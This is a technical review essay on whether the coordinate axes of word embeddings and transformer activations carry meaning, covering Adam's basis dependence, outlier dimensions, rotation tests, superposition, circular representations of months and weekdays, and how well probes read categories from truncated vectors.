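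A fixed vector can also make a direction special without involving any axis. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors by dot product, so rotating both together changes nothing. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) deliberately broke this symmetry by adding random vectors to the queries, whose nonzero average training could not alter. The models could then strengthen or weaken attention to a whole class of tokens (words or pieces of words) by pointing its keys along that average or against it. This gave one direction in the head a readable use, but that direction can be spread over all of the head's coordinates.

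### Optimizers that rescale each coordinate

The usual optimizer for language models is Adam or a close variant. It keeps running averages of each gradient entry and its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Coordinates with small gradients therefore move about as far as those with large ones.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces Adam's dependence on axes to its squaring of each gradient entry. Rotating the axes so that the gradient (3, 4) lies along the first one turns it into (5, 0). Squaring the entries after the rotation gives (25, 0). Squaring them first gives (9, 16), which the rotation turns into (18.2, 2.4). The results differ, so Adam's scaling depends on the axes in use.

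On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size. If the gradient is (3, 4), the step is proportional to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the first one points along the gradient, the step is proportional to (1, 0) in the new axes. That is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes, about 8 degrees away from (1, 1). Gradient descent would move along (3, 4) in both cases. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam's steps.

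#### Nine optimizers and a pair of twins

Singh sorted nine optimizers by whether their steps rotate along with the problem. They do for gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and "scalar-Adam", a version of Adam with one shared scale for all coordinates. They don't for Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor, because each applies a nonlinear operation to each coordinate separately.

The test problem was to recover a hidden 40 × 40 table, built from only three patterns, using too few measurements to determine it. The model represented the table as a product of two sets of vectors, much as GloVe does with its table of dot products. All four optimizers in the first group got the relative error below 0.3 at some learning rate, and none of the five in the second group did. The groups differed less clearly on larger tables, where Shampoo often did worse than Adam, and signum did very well when the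 learning rate fell slowly enough.

Dependence on the axes accounts for only part of Adam's disadvantage on this problem. Adam's error was 0.570, and scalar-Adam's was 0.201. A third version, which kept separate scales for the rows of each factor but was unaffected by rotation, had an error of 0.461. Singh attributes about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam to dependence on the axes and the rest to the unequal scaling itself.

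The attention experiment is closer to language models. Singh made two copies of a small transformer and rotated the query and key matrices of each head in one copy in a way that didn't change the function it computed. Both copies then learned addition modulo 47 from the same data in the same order. With gradient descent or scalar-Adam, they differed only by rounding error. With Adam, they moved apart at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as two copies that differed only by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

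Adam also seems to benefit from the stored axes. Maes and colleagues rotated the gradients at random before passing them to Adam, then rotated the resulting steps back. Training slowed by 16% for GPT-2, a small language model, and by 96% for an image transformer, but its speed hardly changed for a ResNet, an older type of image network. Rotations that mixed only weights leading into the same neuron did not slow training.

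These experiments show that Adam's results depend on the axes, but they don't measure whether a concept ends up on one.

### Outlier dimensions and the kurtosis test

The first evidence that the residual stream has special axes was that some of its coordinates take unusually large values. Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch. If large features pointed in random directions, each would spread over all 1,280 coordinates, with about 3% of its length in any one.

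To avoid depending on a cut-off such as 6, they used kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution lies in its extremes. They treated the coordinates of one token's vector as a sample and averaged the result over many tokens. When the coordinates average zero, the kurtosis is

K = d Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)²

Kurtosis here is the number of dimensions divided by the participation ratio. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which matches the baseline for random directions, a participation ratio of a third of the dimensions. In 1,280 dimensions, a kurtosis of 100 would mean a participation ratio of about 13.

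The kurtosis of the model's vectors was far above 3 along the stored axes, but almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation. The high kurtosis therefore came from the stored axes, not from the shape of the data. A kurtosis of 3 is weaker evidence that axes lack meaning, because meaningful axes could also give 3 if their features were normally distributed.

#### Ruling out causes

Elhage and colleagues first replaced layer normalization with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and multiplies by a single learned factor. The model performed as well as before, and its extreme values were, if anything, more pronounced.

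They then considered number precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model changed its loss by less than the difference between two training runs with different random starts.

They also trained models with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one model, all layers shared a rotation. The stream then had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails returned when the vectors were rotated back into the axes the layers computed in. In another model, every read and write had its own rotation, and the tails were only slightly heavy. Both models learned as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need special axes in its residual stream. The large values seem to build up when many layers work in the same axes.

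That left Adam as the most likely cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved it. *S2D* (2026) reviews the later evidence, including a direct comparison of Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed much lower with SGD. The comparison used a model of only 12 million parameters, partly because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

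#### How much of the effect is due to Adam

Results from larger models support the same conclusion, but less clearly. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with Muon, gave the normalization a single scale and added a learned projection after the embedding. They report an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. Because they changed all three things together, the main comparison doesn't show how much the optimizer contributed.

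The architecture also matters. A normalization step divides a vector by its overall size, so one huge coordinate makes all the others smaller. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), transformers use this effect to rescale vectors, and changing the architecture to rescale them explicitly makes activations much smaller, even though training still uses Adam. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, preserve extreme values that mixing by a dense matrix would average away.

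It seems most likely that Adam causes the preference for the stored axes in ordinary transformers, and that the architecture affects how large the outliers grow and how long they persist. It is less clear how this preference leads to huge values on a few axes.

We may therefore learn something about a model's axes from its optimizer, but only if we know which optimizer trained which part. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, note that embeddings often still get Adam-style updates even when Muon or a similar method trains the hidden layers. They also describe SOAP, another recent optimizer, as a form of Adam that works in axes computed from the gradients. Such a method could favour axes other than the stored ones.

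Outliers are also weak evidence about categories. A coordinate that equals 50 for every token raises the kurtosis, but its entry in every category direction is zero because each direction is a difference between two means. The participation ratios of the 1,036 concept vectors described earlier are more relevant, and they suggest a real but moderate preference for some coordinates. The later discussion of single features covers whether outlier dimensions represent anything.

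### Independently trained models

McCann's results are strong evidence that training does not line up every concept with an axis. If it did, two models that learned the same concepts would have the same axes in a different order, perhaps with some signs flipped. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start. Pythia-70m is a small language model with 512 coordinates in its residual stream. McCann ran the same text through pairs of these models and found the rotation R that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's.

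The size of the rotation is the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of R and those of the identity matrix. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should have a size of √(2 × 512) = 32.00, and the average over 56 comparisons was 31.99. The rotation angles also followed the distribution expected of random rotations.

The match with 32.00 does not show whether R is a random matrix or a random reordering of the coordinates, because both give a distance of about 32. A random reordering moves nearly all the coordinates, and each one that moves adds 2 to the squared distance. McCann's comparison with the closest reordering is a better test. If R only reordered the coordinates, its distance from the closest reordering would be 0. If it also flipped their signs at random, the distance would be about 23. The actual distance was 29.6, which McCann considers normal for a random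 matrix.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to the others. This kind of network rewrites each vector as a combination of a few learned directions. In the deeper layers, McCann's did worse than always predicting the average vector. After the rotation, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variance. But the rotation doesn't account for all the differences between models. It raised the average correlation in the activity of individual learned features across models from nearly zero to only 0.25 to 0.44.

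#### Do the two results conflict?

The kurtosis result and McCann's comparison conflict less than they first seem to. Kurtosis is a property of one model and depends heavily on a few extreme coordinates. McCann's comparison measures agreement between two models and weights all 512 coordinates equally. If 10 coordinates in one model matched 10 in the other exactly and the rest were random, the distance to the closest reordering would fall by only about 1%. Two models could also each favour their own axes but place different concepts on them.

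Noise largely determines the fitted rotation R in directions where the vectors hardly vary, which makes R look more random overall than it may be in the important directions.

Together, the two findings rule out the idea that most concepts have their own axis, and that it is the same axis in every run. They are consistent with a few special coordinates and a mild preference among the rest. A coordinate's label doesn't carry over to another training run, and it may not last through a single run. In one Pythia model, McCann compared a layer after 3,000 steps with the same layer after 143,000 steps and found a rotation of size 16.8, about half the value for unrelated models.

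### GloVe vectors trained twice

Şenel and colleagues ran a similar check on word vectors by training GloVe a second time on the same text from a different random start. They describe the results as nearly identical apart from the order of the dimensions, with a similar number of peaks for each category and a similar total score. They conclude that their findings, including the contrast between mathematics and animals, don't depend on the random start.

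The optimizer may explain why some vector spaces have meaningful axes and others do not. Rotating all of GloVe's vectors together leaves its loss unchanged, but Pennington and colleagues trained it with AdaGrad, which, like Adam, gives each coordinate its own step size based on its past gradients. AdaGrad's updates depend on how the coordinates are rotated but not on their order, so we would expect any special axes to return in a different order when the model is retrained. Word2vec training usually uses plain gradient descent, so by the same reasoning its axes should be close to arbitrary.

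But a similar number of peaks is weak evidence. Two random orientations would also give similar numbers, because the entries of any random direction have roughly the same distribution. The total scores would be similar too, since they depend mostly on how far a category lies from other words, which rotation doesn't change. Şenel and colleagues also did not publish the figures for the second run.

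With arbitrary axes, mathematics and animals should both look about as spread out as a random direction, and any small difference between them should vary from run to run. If mathematics is clearly more concentrated in both runs, the axes can't be arbitrary. Comparing the participation ratios of all 110 categories in both runs would show whether the differences between categories recur, and retraining GloVe with plain gradient descent would test whether AdaGrad is responsible.

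### A test with random rotations

The random-rotation control described earlier works without any knowledge of how the vectors were made. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, applied the underlying operation to the 70-billion-parameter model LLAMA2-70B in order to store it with fewer bits. Rotating its hidden state removed the outliers without changing the output. The test takes five steps:

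1. Measure the concentration in the stored vectors, for example as the accuracy of a probe that uses the best 30 coordinates.
2. Fill a d × d matrix with independent draws from a normal distribution and apply a QR decomposition, a standard routine that splits a matrix into two factors. The factor Q is a random rotation (or a rotation plus a reflection, which makes no difference here).
3. Multiply every vector by the same Q, and check that a few dot products have stayed the same.
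4. Repeat the whole measurement, including the choice of the best 30 coordinates.
5. Do this for at least 100 different rotations and compare the original result with the range of rotated ones.

If the best 30 coordinates give 95% accuracy in the stored vectors and between 88% and 92% after rotation, the stored axes represent the category in fewer coordinates than chance would explain. If the stored vectors instead give 90%, the 30 coordinates worked only because that many are enough in any set of axes. A probe that uses the whole vector should score about the same before and after rotation. If it doesn't, the code probably has a mistake.

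The participation ratio of a category direction can be compared with the baseline for random directions without computing any rotations, because randomly rotating a fixed direction gives a random direction.

Someone who tests many categories should use more rotations, because among 110 categories with no relation to the axes, about one will beat all 100 rotations by chance.

Outlier dimensions can also produce a false positive. If one coordinate varies 20 times as much as the others, the average of almost any small set of words will differ from the rest mainly on that coordinate, so even a random set will look concentrated. For example, a direction with one entry of 20 and 299 entries of 1 has a participation ratio of about 3. We can detect such false positives by running the test on random sets of the same size as the category. We can also rescale all coordinates to the same variance before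 measuring and rotating. If the concentration disappears after rescaling, it came from the scale of a few coordinates and is weak evidence about the category.

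## Why categories in the same space differ in spread

GloVe represents mathematics in fewer axes than animals, but both categories share the same 300 axes, so the choice of axes can't fully explain the difference. It must also depend on how writers use the words, how similar a category's members are, and how many other concepts the vectors have to hold. Most theories of these causes describe the number of directions or principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. These theories explain spread over the stored coordinates only if the stored axes partly line up with those components.

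### Topics that a word2vec-like model learns first

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out how a simplified version of word2vec learns. Word2vec's own loss is too complicated to solve, so they replaced it with a polynomial that approximates it well when the dot products between word vectors are small. They also gave each word one vector instead of separate ones for its roles as centre word and neighbour, and gave less weight to very common word pairs.

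With these changes, training fits the words' dot products to a target table M*. If Pᵢ is the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding i and j near each other, the target is

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

The product PᵢPⱼ is the rate at which the two words would appear together by chance. The target is 0 for words that appear together at that rate, 1 for three times that rate, and −2 for words that never appear together, and it can't exceed 2. The logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ, a more traditional target, has no lower limit, so fitting it directly puts too much weight on pairs that rarely appear together. On a standard set of word analogies, a direct fit to M* scored 66%, close to word2vec's 68%, while a direct fit to the logarithm scored 8%.

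Any symmetric table of this kind is a sum of simple patterns:

M* = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern vₖ gives every word a score, and λₖ is the pattern's strength. The patterns are perpendicular to one another. A model with d dimensions fits M* best by keeping the d strongest patterns. A word's coordinate on component k is then √λₖ times its score in vₖ.

If training starts from very small random vectors, the model learns these components one at a time. The variance along component k follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value s up to λₖ, which takes a time of about

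τₖ = (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/s)

With s = 0.0001, a pattern of strength 10 takes 1.2 units of time and a pattern of strength 1 takes 9.2. The strong pattern is therefore complete before the weak one has grown noticeably. Real word2vec training followed similar steps, although its components mixed slightly.

The strongest patterns are broad topics. In a word2vec model trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the words closest to the top component were personal names such as "scott" and "michael". The next two components were about government and geography, and the eleventh was about war. The hundredth had no clear theme, and its closest words included "northern", "worker", "laid" and "oak".

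#### From topics to categories

This theory may explain why categories differ in spread, although Karkada and colleagues did not apply it to that question. Let a be a list of weights, with 1/n for each of a category's n members and −1/(N − n) for each of the N − n other words. The category direction's entry on component k is then √λₖ (a · vₖ). If a is a multiple of the top pattern, v₁, then a · vₖ is zero for all the other patterns, because the patterns are perpendicular, and the category needs only one component. If a instead overlaps equally with 20 patterns of equal strength and no others, the participation ratio over components is 20.

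By inference, a category should need few components if it coincides with one strong topic and many if it cuts across topics. Words such as "theorem" and "integer" occur mostly in mathematical text, but animal words occur in articles about farming, food, heraldry, sports teams and evolution. Animal words therefore probably overlap with many patterns.

The theory can explain the contrast between mathematics and animals in the stored coordinates only if GloVe's axes partly line up with topics, perhaps because of AdaGrad. Karkada and colleagues did not compare their model with GloVe. A simple check would be to compute each category's participation ratio over the principal components of the GloVe vectors as well as over the stored axes.

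The closest evidence concerns differences between pairs of words, such as "went" minus "going". Karkada and colleagues found that a few strong components carry most of what such pairs share. For verb tenses, many of these components were related to history or change over time. As they added dimensions to the model, the shared signal first grew relative to the noise and then shrank, so the later components contributed mostly noise. So a concept can involve many components while only a few of them are informative. But a change of tense differs from membership in a category, and each type of pair had only about 30 examples.

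#### Broad and narrow categories

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, reached a similar result for models that predict the next word. Their table records which words can follow which contexts, and a simplified model again learns the stronger patterns in it faster. They illustrated this with a tiny dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", each completed with the name of a plant or animal. The sign of one component separated animals from plants. Specifying mammals took two components, and specifying felines took three.

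In this dataset the broadest category needs the fewest components, but in the GloVe vectors animals are spread across many dimensions. The results are compatible because the contrast between animals and plants dominates the toy sentences, while no similar contrast dominates Wikipedia. A category's breadth may therefore matter less than whether the text has a strong contrast at that level. A single direction can also pick out felines, but it is a weighted sum of all three components.

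### The members of the category

#### Tight and loose clusters

Şenel and colleagues attribute the high total score of metals to tight clustering. Tight clustering does not by itself make a category concentrated, but it can lower the measured spread by reducing sampling noise. Suppose a category's true direction is a shift of 2 on one of 300 dimensions, which gives a participation ratio of 1, and we estimate that direction from 20 words. If the words vary around their centre with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every dimension, the estimated direction has a participation ratio of about 4. If the standard deviation is 1, the ratio is about 19. A loose category can therefore look diffuse only because its average is harder to estimate, so a fair comparison needs more words for loose categories or a correction for the noise.

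#### Subtypes

A category's average also mixes its subtypes. Suppose animals consist of equal numbers of pets, livestock, fish and insects, and each group is shifted by 2 on its own dimension. The category direction is then (½, ½, ½, ½), which has a participation ratio of 4 and a length of only 1. Each animal is shifted by 1 along this shared direction but by 2 along its subtype's direction. Subtypes can therefore make a category more diffuse and harder to detect with a single direction. This may also apply to tools, which include things found in kitchens, gardens and operating rooms.

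We could test whether subtypes cause the animal category's spread by measuring the spread of each subtype separately. If they do, each subtype should be more concentrated than the whole category.

#### Groupings that people make

People can also group words by properties that hardly affect which words occur together. Şenel and colleagues give as examples "sun", "lemon" and "honey", which share a color, and "snail", "tractor" and "tortoise", which are all slow. Few texts mention a snail and a tractor together, so the word vectors in such a group may have little in common. The group's category direction would then be mostly an average of unrelated vectors and look like a random direction.

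This could affect some of their 110 categories, which started as word lists on an educational website. They removed lists that were based on grammar or seemed too specific, but a classroom list of pirate vocabulary still reflects how a teacher chose to group words. The baseline of random sets of the same size would also show which categories have a shared direction, and it makes sense to measure spread only for those.

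#### One category in different contexts

A language model's vectors depend on context, so the difference between animal words and other words may point one way in recipes and another in biology articles. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied this problem in a simple network without nonlinearities. Its inputs varied in shape and color, and they measured the cosine α between the direction for shape among red objects and the direction for shape among blue ones. By the end of training it reaches

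α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ measures how strong the interaction between shape and color is in the inputs, relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the outputs the network has to produce. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6. The average of the two directions then accounts for 80% of their squared length, and a second direction accounts for the remaining 20%. If either ν is zero, the two directions are identical, so one is enough.

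The exact formula covers only two yes-or-no concepts in a linear network. In networks with ReLU, the alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the outputs. Yang and colleagues proved that the two nonlinearities they studied make the directions less consistent, and found evidence of this in the language model Gemma 4. A category's spread may therefore differ between vectors taken just before and just after a nonlinearity.

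### Crowding

Superposition lets a model store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a small network that compresses a list of n features x into m dimensions and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. The loss is Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

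When a network has two dimensions for five features, how it stores them depends on S, the probability that a feature is absent. When all features are always present, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and does not store the rest. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

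In the pentagon, a feature with a value of 1 produces false readings of 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two features. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones. This works well when one feature is active at a time, but when several are active, their false readings add up. If each feature is present 10% of the time, two particular features occur together in only 1% of inputs, so storing more features is worth an occasional error. Without ReLU, the network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

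#### How much room there is

A large model has much more room for concepts than a two-dimensional space. The typical cosine between two random directions in m dimensions is about 1/√m, or 1/64 (0.016) when m is 4,096. If 100 other concepts are active at the same strength in random directions, they add noise of about √100/64, or 0.16, to the reading of any one concept. If 4,096 are active, the noise is as large as the signal. The number of concepts active at once is therefore the main limit, rather than the number stored.

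According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the directions for frequent concepts may overlap less than those for rare concepts, because errors on frequent concepts add more to the training loss. Very regular arrangements can keep overlaps small for about m²/2 directions in m dimensions, or about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. With more directions, some must overlap more.

Crowding explains why most concepts can't have a coordinate to themselves, but it doesn't determine how many coordinates each one uses. Elhage and colleagues say a feature has a dedicated dimension when its direction is perpendicular to those of all other features. That direction can still involve every coordinate, because the compressed layer h has no nonlinearity to single out its axes. The toy model does not show that important or frequent semantic categories take fewer coordinates in a layer of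 neurons, though it would be reasonable to expect this.

#### Concepts that occur together

Unlike the toy model's features, real words do not occur independently of one another. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to compress this record and then recover it.

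Overlap between directions can help when words are correlated. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, so when both words are in a passage, each makes the other easier to recover. In 81% of passages that contained "Beatles", the network recovered the word better with its context than without. If the directions for related words overlap, the network can also use fewer directions and smaller weights. The words formed clear clusters by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalized large weights.

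Prieto and colleagues also found that groups of words in the same network can be arranged differently. In small networks, both the months and the first ten Roman numerals formed ordered patterns. In larger ones, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the numerals kept their order. Prieto and colleagues attribute this difference to word frequency and correlation. Twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length vary along 11 directions around their average, while a circle needs only two, so a larger network can increase the number of directions a category takes. But the study's evidence is about overlap between words and does not show how many stored coordinates either group uses.

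### Categories on circles and curves

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* gives a test for whether a category needs more than one direction, as the days of the week do. A representation is irreducible if no rotation splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. For example, a representation of latitude and longitude could be split if the two varied independently. Points on a circle can't be split this way because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

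The paper describes a search for irreducible representations in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, based on groups of similar directions from sparse autoencoders. The search found circles for days and months in both models. Changing the circular representations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B affected their answers to questions that involve adding days or months, which is evidence that the models use the circles.

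#### Why the months form a circle

The circle probably comes from the text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed that how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February are about as strongly associated as November and December. In a table with this symmetry, the patterns vₖ are waves around the calendar. Each wave comes as a sine and a cosine of equal strength, which together form a circle.

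If the association fades exponentially with distance, a word at position x in the year, scaled to run from −1 to 1, has coordinates proportional to

aₙ cos(πnx) and aₙ sin(πnx), with aₙ² = 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)

for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where σ sets how slowly the association fades. With σ = 1 and many evenly spaced words, the first circle holds 59% of the variance and the second holds 16%. A plot of the two strongest components therefore shows a circle, and adding more components reveals ripples.

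In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found two such circles in vectors trained on 17 million words of Wikipedia. Neighbouring months were about 31 degrees apart on one circle and 66 on the other, close to the expected 30 and 60. They also extended the theory to other shapes, predicting that concepts arranged on a sphere, such as stars in the sky, take directions in groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on. Five of the seven language models they examined fit this pattern. The shape of a concept can therefore set a minimum number of directions, however closely related its members are.

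The circle of months also depends on words other than the month names. Karkada and colleagues took the 2026 paper's Wikipedia table and removed all information about which months occur together. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carry enough information to restore it. Adding non-seasonal words such as "one" and "seventeen" to the months did not restore it. This supports the broader idea that a category's geometry depends on patterns across the vocabulary as well as on its own members.

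#### Character counts

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model must track how many characters are in the current line. The researchers averaged its internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions held 95% of the variance among the averages. The counts form a twisting curve in this six-dimensional space.

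A single direction can predict the count well, with an R² of 0.985, but it doesn't separate neighbouring counts clearly. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them, but that would take 150 directions. A curve that bends through six directions is a compromise.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this space. Removing it greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the vector with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

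#### Seven days or a continuous week

Vectors can lie on a circle without every point on the circle having a meaning. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that mentioning an early or late time of day moves a weekday's vector toward the previous or next day, which suggests that the model represents the week as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between hours of the day lay outside the plane of the circle.

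When Gupta and colleagues moved a vector around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Weekday vectors from ordinary web text also formed seven clusters. Representing the days still takes two directions, but they seem to be seven separate states arranged in a circle, so a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday may not represent anything.

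### Evidence from concentrated and diffuse categories

Only the coherence explanation comes from a direct comparison of semantic categories in one set of word vectors, and the evidence for it is limited. Şenel and colleagues compared total scores and did not test whether tighter categories are also more concentrated. The effect of topics is a plausible inference from a well-supported theory of learning. The effects of subtypes and human groupings are plausible but untested. Superposition has strong support in small networks, but not as an explanation of why mathematics takes fewer coordinates than animals. The evidence for circles and curves includes experiments on working language models, but it concerns the number of directions.

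The 110 categories could provide a fairer test. For each one, we could measure the average similarity between its members, the number of clusters they form, how frequent the words are and how many strong components it overlaps with. We could then see which of these predicts the participation ratio, using the same number of words from every category.

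## Reading a category from whole or shortened vectors

A linear probe can often read a category accurately even if no single dimension carries much information about it. The probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, so many weak signals can combine into a strong one. How many dimensions we can discard depends on how strong the combined signal is and whether the dimensions provide separate or redundant evidence.

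### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a category's members average 0.1 standard deviations higher than other items on each of 300 dimensions, and the dimensions vary independently within each group. If both groups are equally common, a guess based on one dimension is right only 52% of the time. Adding up all 300 coordinates puts the two averages 300 × 0.1 = 30 units apart. The standard deviation grows only to √300 = 17.3 units, because independent deviations partly cancel. The groups are then 30/17.3 = 1.73 standard deviations apart, and a guess based on the sum is right about 81% of the time.

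More generally, if dᵢ is the separation on dimension i in standard deviations, the squares add:

D² = d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …

The best possible accuracy is Φ(D/2), where Φ(x) is the area under the bell curve to the left of x. In the example, D² is 300 × 0.01 = 3.

Removing a random half of the dimensions leaves D² = 1.5, a separation of 1.22 and an accuracy of about 73%. If a single dimension held the whole separation of 1.73, a random half would either keep it and give 81% accuracy or lose it and give 50%, for an average of about 65%. Spreading a category over more dimensions therefore protects it against random losses, though it makes no difference to a probe on the whole vector.

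The following accuracies are for categories spread evenly over 300 independent dimensions.

| Total separation | All 300 | Random 150 | Random 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 81% | 73% | 61% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 74% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 98% | 83% |

Under these assumptions, halving the vector never costs more than 10% of the original accuracy, whatever the separation.

These figures assume that the probe has the best weights, but in practice we have to estimate them. If we set the weights to the differences between the group means in a sample, 100 examples per group give about 69% accuracy in the 1.73 case, and 1,000 give about 79%. If the category is concentrated in a few dimensions, probes that select dimensions can avoid much of the noise in the estimated weights.

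#### Correlated dimensions

Real dimensions are rarely independent. Suppose each pair in the example has a correlation of ρ within each group. For N dimensions with a separation of d each, the total becomes

D² = Nd² / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A correlation of only 0.01 between the noise in different coordinates lowers the accuracy from 81% to 67%. Removing half the dimensions then lowers it only to 65%, and adding more dimensions could never raise it above 69%. The shared noise moves all the coordinates up or down together, as the category does, so averaging can't remove it.

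Neuroscientists have studied the same problem in brains. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded about 330 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were watching moving patterns. They modelled the information in N neurons, a quantity closely related to D², as

I = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I∞)

where c is what each neuron would add without the limiting noise and I∞ is the ceiling. The equation for correlated dimensions is a special case, with a ceiling of d²/ρ. When they shuffled the trials to break the correlations, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons. They estimate that tens of thousands of neurons hold 95% of the information about the direction of movement, in a region with hundreds of thousands. Most neurons carry some of it, but a reader needs only a fraction of them.

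Correlation can also improve accuracy when noise pushes two neurons in opposite directions while the signal moves them in the same direction, as Hofmann and Chacron (2018) explain in *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways*. For two dimensions with a separation of 1 each, the best accuracy is 76% without correlation, 72% with a correlation of 0.5 and 84% with −0.5.

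### Removing random dimensions from text embeddings

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six text encoders, which are models that turn texts into vectors, on 12 classification and 14 retrieval tasks. They report that removing a random half of the dimensions lowered scores by less than 10%, though retrieval with one encoder fell further. Classification scores stayed at 95% to 98% of their original level. Scores for retrieval, which means finding relevant documents for a query, stayed at 94% or more with five of the encoders but fell to 87% with the sixth, Contriever.

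To find out why a random cut has little effect, the researchers removed one dimension at a time. For 430 of E5-large's 1,024 dimensions, removing that dimension alone raised the average classification score. Their proposed explanation is that a random cut removes harmful dimensions along with helpful ones.

That is possible, but pooling alone predicts a drop of less than 10% for two equally common classes with evenly spread evidence. Single dimensions also changed E5-large's score of about 0.714 only in the fourth decimal place, so chance could decide whether many of them count as harmful. In the encoder MPNet, over 20% of the dimensions were harmful in five of 13 retrieval datasets, and none were harmful in all 13. If each dimension had an independent 40% chance of being harmful in each dataset, we would expect 22% to be harmful in exactly five and almost none in all 13.

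There is better evidence that some dimensions hurt particular tasks. Removing only the harmful dimensions improved retrieval with the encoder Sentence-T5, although a convincing test would have to choose those dimensions on one set of queries and remove them on another. *Learning to Select* (2026) describes a method that predicts which dimensions to use for each query, and it retrieved best with roughly 20% to 40% of the dimensions. A dimension that adds noise to one search may therefore be useful in another.

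Takeshita and colleagues also tried to rule out redundancy. They saved copies of two encoders at different points in training. The average correlation between dimensions fell during training, but they found that the copies withstood truncation about equally well. However, an average over all pairs of dimensions doesn't show whether the shared noise lies along a particular category's direction, where a correlation of 0.01 can matter.

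#### When random removal does harm

The number of classes affects how much of a vector we can remove. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained probes on random subsets of neurons in the last hidden layer of image networks. With ResNet50, reaching 90% of the full accuracy took a random 10% of the neurons on a task with 10 classes and 80% on a task with 102 kinds of flowers. They also warn that the losses can fall unevenly across classes, so a good average may hide a large loss for one category.

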